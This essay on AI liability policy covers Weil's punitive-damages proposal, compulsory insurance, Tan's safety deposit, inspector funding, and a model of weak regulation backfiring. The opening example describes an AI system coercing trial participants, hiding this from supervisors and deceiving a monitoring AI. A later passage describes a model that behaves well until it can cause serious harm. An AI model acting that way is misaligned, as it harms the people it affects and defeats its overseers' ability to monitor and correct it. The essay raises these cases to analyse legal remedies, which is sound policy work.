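In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and tricks or pressures people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and deceives a second AI system that monitors it. The drug does $100,000 of damage to each of 100 participants. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. The participants would share $10 million in ordinary damages and $2 billion in punitive damages, about $20 million each.

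Weil acknowledges that American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and dislike awards that are a high multiple of the ordinary damages. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and Weil's is 200 times. The award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate, since a chance of 0.02% instead of 0.2% would reduce it to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same kind of estimate when they decide how strict a rule should be, and they do so before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has a real failure to study.

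The proposal also depends on a near miss happening before a catastrophe. If only one in ten such deployments led to a lawsuit before a catastrophe, a $2 billion award would give developers an expected bill of $0.2 billion. Courts would have to award $20 billion to bring the expected bill back to $2 billion. The smaller developer owns only $20 billion, so it would again be judgment-proof for any larger risk. Weil accepts that the proposal works badly if near misses are unlikely.

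Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study products such as self-driving cars, which can cause ordinary accidents but may also carry an extreme risk whose harm no one could pay for. They find that making firms pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can benefit society, because it discourages firms from giving AI too much autonomy. A well-designed liability rule can produce the best outcome when research makes the product safer in general, but no liability rule can when reducing the extreme risk takes separate research. In a later version, published in *The Economic Journal*, they add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better in that case.

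The work that prevents small AI disasters may not prevent large ones. Better isolation of test systems probably prevents both, but training models not to cheat in ways people notice may do nothing about a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to cause serious harm.

Weil still puts liability at the center of AI policy, mainly because it makes developers bear risks they now impose on other people. Weil also argues that nothing short of a global ban on developing very capable AI, among the rules a regulator could write today, would ensure that it is safe. Some direct rules would fill the gaps in liability, and could cover published model weights and protection against foreign governments' hackers, which a developer may be unable to manage however much it stands to lose.

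#### Compulsory insurance

The law could instead require developers to buy insurance before releasing a model. Full coverage for the $100 billion disaster would cost at least $2 billion, the expected harm, and the developer would pay this whether or not the disaster happened. The premium therefore works like a Pigouvian tax, except that an insurer sets the rate. Insurance also helps with developers who underestimate the risk, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate instead of theirs.

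Whether insurance makes developers more careful depends on what the insurer can check. If it can verify the safeguard that halves the risk, it can cut the premium by $1 billion, and the developer will buy the safeguard at any price below that. If it can't, the premium is the same with or without the safeguard, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. Without insurance, the developer would have paid up to $0.2 billion for it. Shavell proves that firms with full compulsory coverage take no care if insurers can't observe how careful they are. He expects insurers to find it easier to confirm that a safety device is in place than to judge how well a company trains its staff. Insurance would therefore work best for the safeguards that a government inspector could also check.

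In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) suggests that the design of the insurance market could help make developers comply. Insurers have sometimes audited their customers, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter laws. They have also charged too little to win market share, and some have encouraged customers to hide information. Trout recommends an insurance requirement that covers only catastrophic risks and leads to a single specialized insurer, preferably a *mutual*, which its customers own. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut, and developers who owned it together would each have a stake in the others' safety.

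But if the developers own the insurer, it may share their optimism about the risks and set its premiums too low. Its funds would also be limited. The five developers with $20 billion each could cover the $100 billion disaster only by risking everything they own, and nobody could insure a $10 trillion one. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject, though it didn't fund the research.

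#### A deposit the developer can lose

A third approach, which Tan (2026) proposes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is for a developer of human-level AI to place capital with an independent custodian before deployment. The developer would lose this money if it deployed the system without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. Because the custodian would already hold the money, the government wouldn't have to collect it from a bankrupt company.

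Tan's argument starts from a race between two rivals. Suppose the winner gets $100 billion if its system is safe and the loser gets nothing. Deployment costs $10 billion, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each side $1 trillion. In billions of dollars, a side that deploys first expects

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = −20.

A side that waits while its rival deploys expects to lose 100, because it suffers the catastrophe without any chance of the prize. Both therefore want to deploy first, even though the winner expects to lose money. Tan calls this the "suicide region". Making the catastrophe ten times worse wouldn't help, since it would hurt the side that waits just as much.

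A deposit changes the comparison because only the side that deploys can lose it. In Tan's equations, the developer loses the deposit only if its system is unsafe, which has a 10% probability here. The deposit would have to exceed $800 billion to prevent the deployment in this example. It would have to be $2 trillion, twice the cost of the catastrophe to each side, to prevent every deployment that leaves the two sides worse off in total. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much, but argues that a smaller deposit would still reduce the temptation to rush.

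The deposit can be much smaller if the developer is certain to lose it for deploying without a certificate, which is how Tan describes the scheme in words. Just over $80 billion would then be enough in the example, though that is still more than most companies could set aside. Fines can also be smaller when they are more certain.

The scheme also needs somebody who can certify that the system is safe. The deposit is therefore a way to enforce a performance standard, and that standard is still hard to write. If officials can't tell a safe system from an unsafe one, a developer might lose its deposit over a harmless model or recover it after releasing a dangerous one. And if the rivals are countries instead of companies, it isn't clear who could make them pay a deposit.

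Tan suggests combining the deposit with an agreement to share the winnings. If the loser in the example received about 48% of the prize, neither side would deploy until doing so raised their combined payoff. Without such an agreement, Tan doubts that even a serious accident would slow the race, because the winner would still take everything.

#### Taxes that pay for inspectors

An ordinary tax can help too, if the revenue raises the chance of catching violations. When inspectors catch one violation in ten, a fine must exceed $500 million to make the $50 million safeguard worthwhile. If more inspectors meant that one in two were caught, a fine just over $100 million would be enough. Faivre and Cen's idea of spending AI taxes on enforcement would be most useful where legislators won't approve very large fines. But more inspectors won't help much while the maximum fine is $1 million, because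 Northgate would save $49 million by skipping the safeguard even if it were certain to be caught.

### Putting the standard on the wrong company

Even a developer that obeys the rules can leave the safety work to someone else. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can make the final product less safe than it would be without any rule. They call a rule weak if it demands little, and every company in their model obeys it.

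The model has a regulator, a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use, such as medicine. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both. The developer then brings the model to safety level b, and the specialist raises it to a final level s. The two companies share the revenue, which grows with s because customers pay more for a safer product. With the simplest numbers and an equal split, the profits are

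developer: s/2 − b²

specialist: s/2 − (s − b)².

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 0.25 to the product's safety, so the final level is 0.5. If the law requires the specialist to deliver a level of at least 0.4, which is below the existing level, the developer can add nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.4 anyway. The developer saves the cost of its own safety work and makes slightly more profit, but the final safety level falls to 0.4.

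| Rule | Safety from the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, there is always some weak standard that backfires when applied to the specialist alone, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue. A standard at or above the unregulated level can't backfire. It may still hurt the specialist, which makes no profit in the third row because the developer does only enough to keep the specialist in business.

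In the last row, both companies earn more than they would without regulation, and the product is twice as safe. Promises alone couldn't achieve this, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn more by cutting back on safety. A rule that binds both companies makes the promise believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

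The model fits everyday failures better than catastrophes. A hospital will pay more for software that makes fewer mistakes, but it has little reason to pay extra for an AI system that is less useful to terrorists in another country. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company would provide any without a rule, so a weak standard couldn't reduce it. The risk of backfiring is greatest when standards are low and apply only to the industries that use AI. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois place their duties on the developer, so it can't meet them by leaving the work to a hospital.
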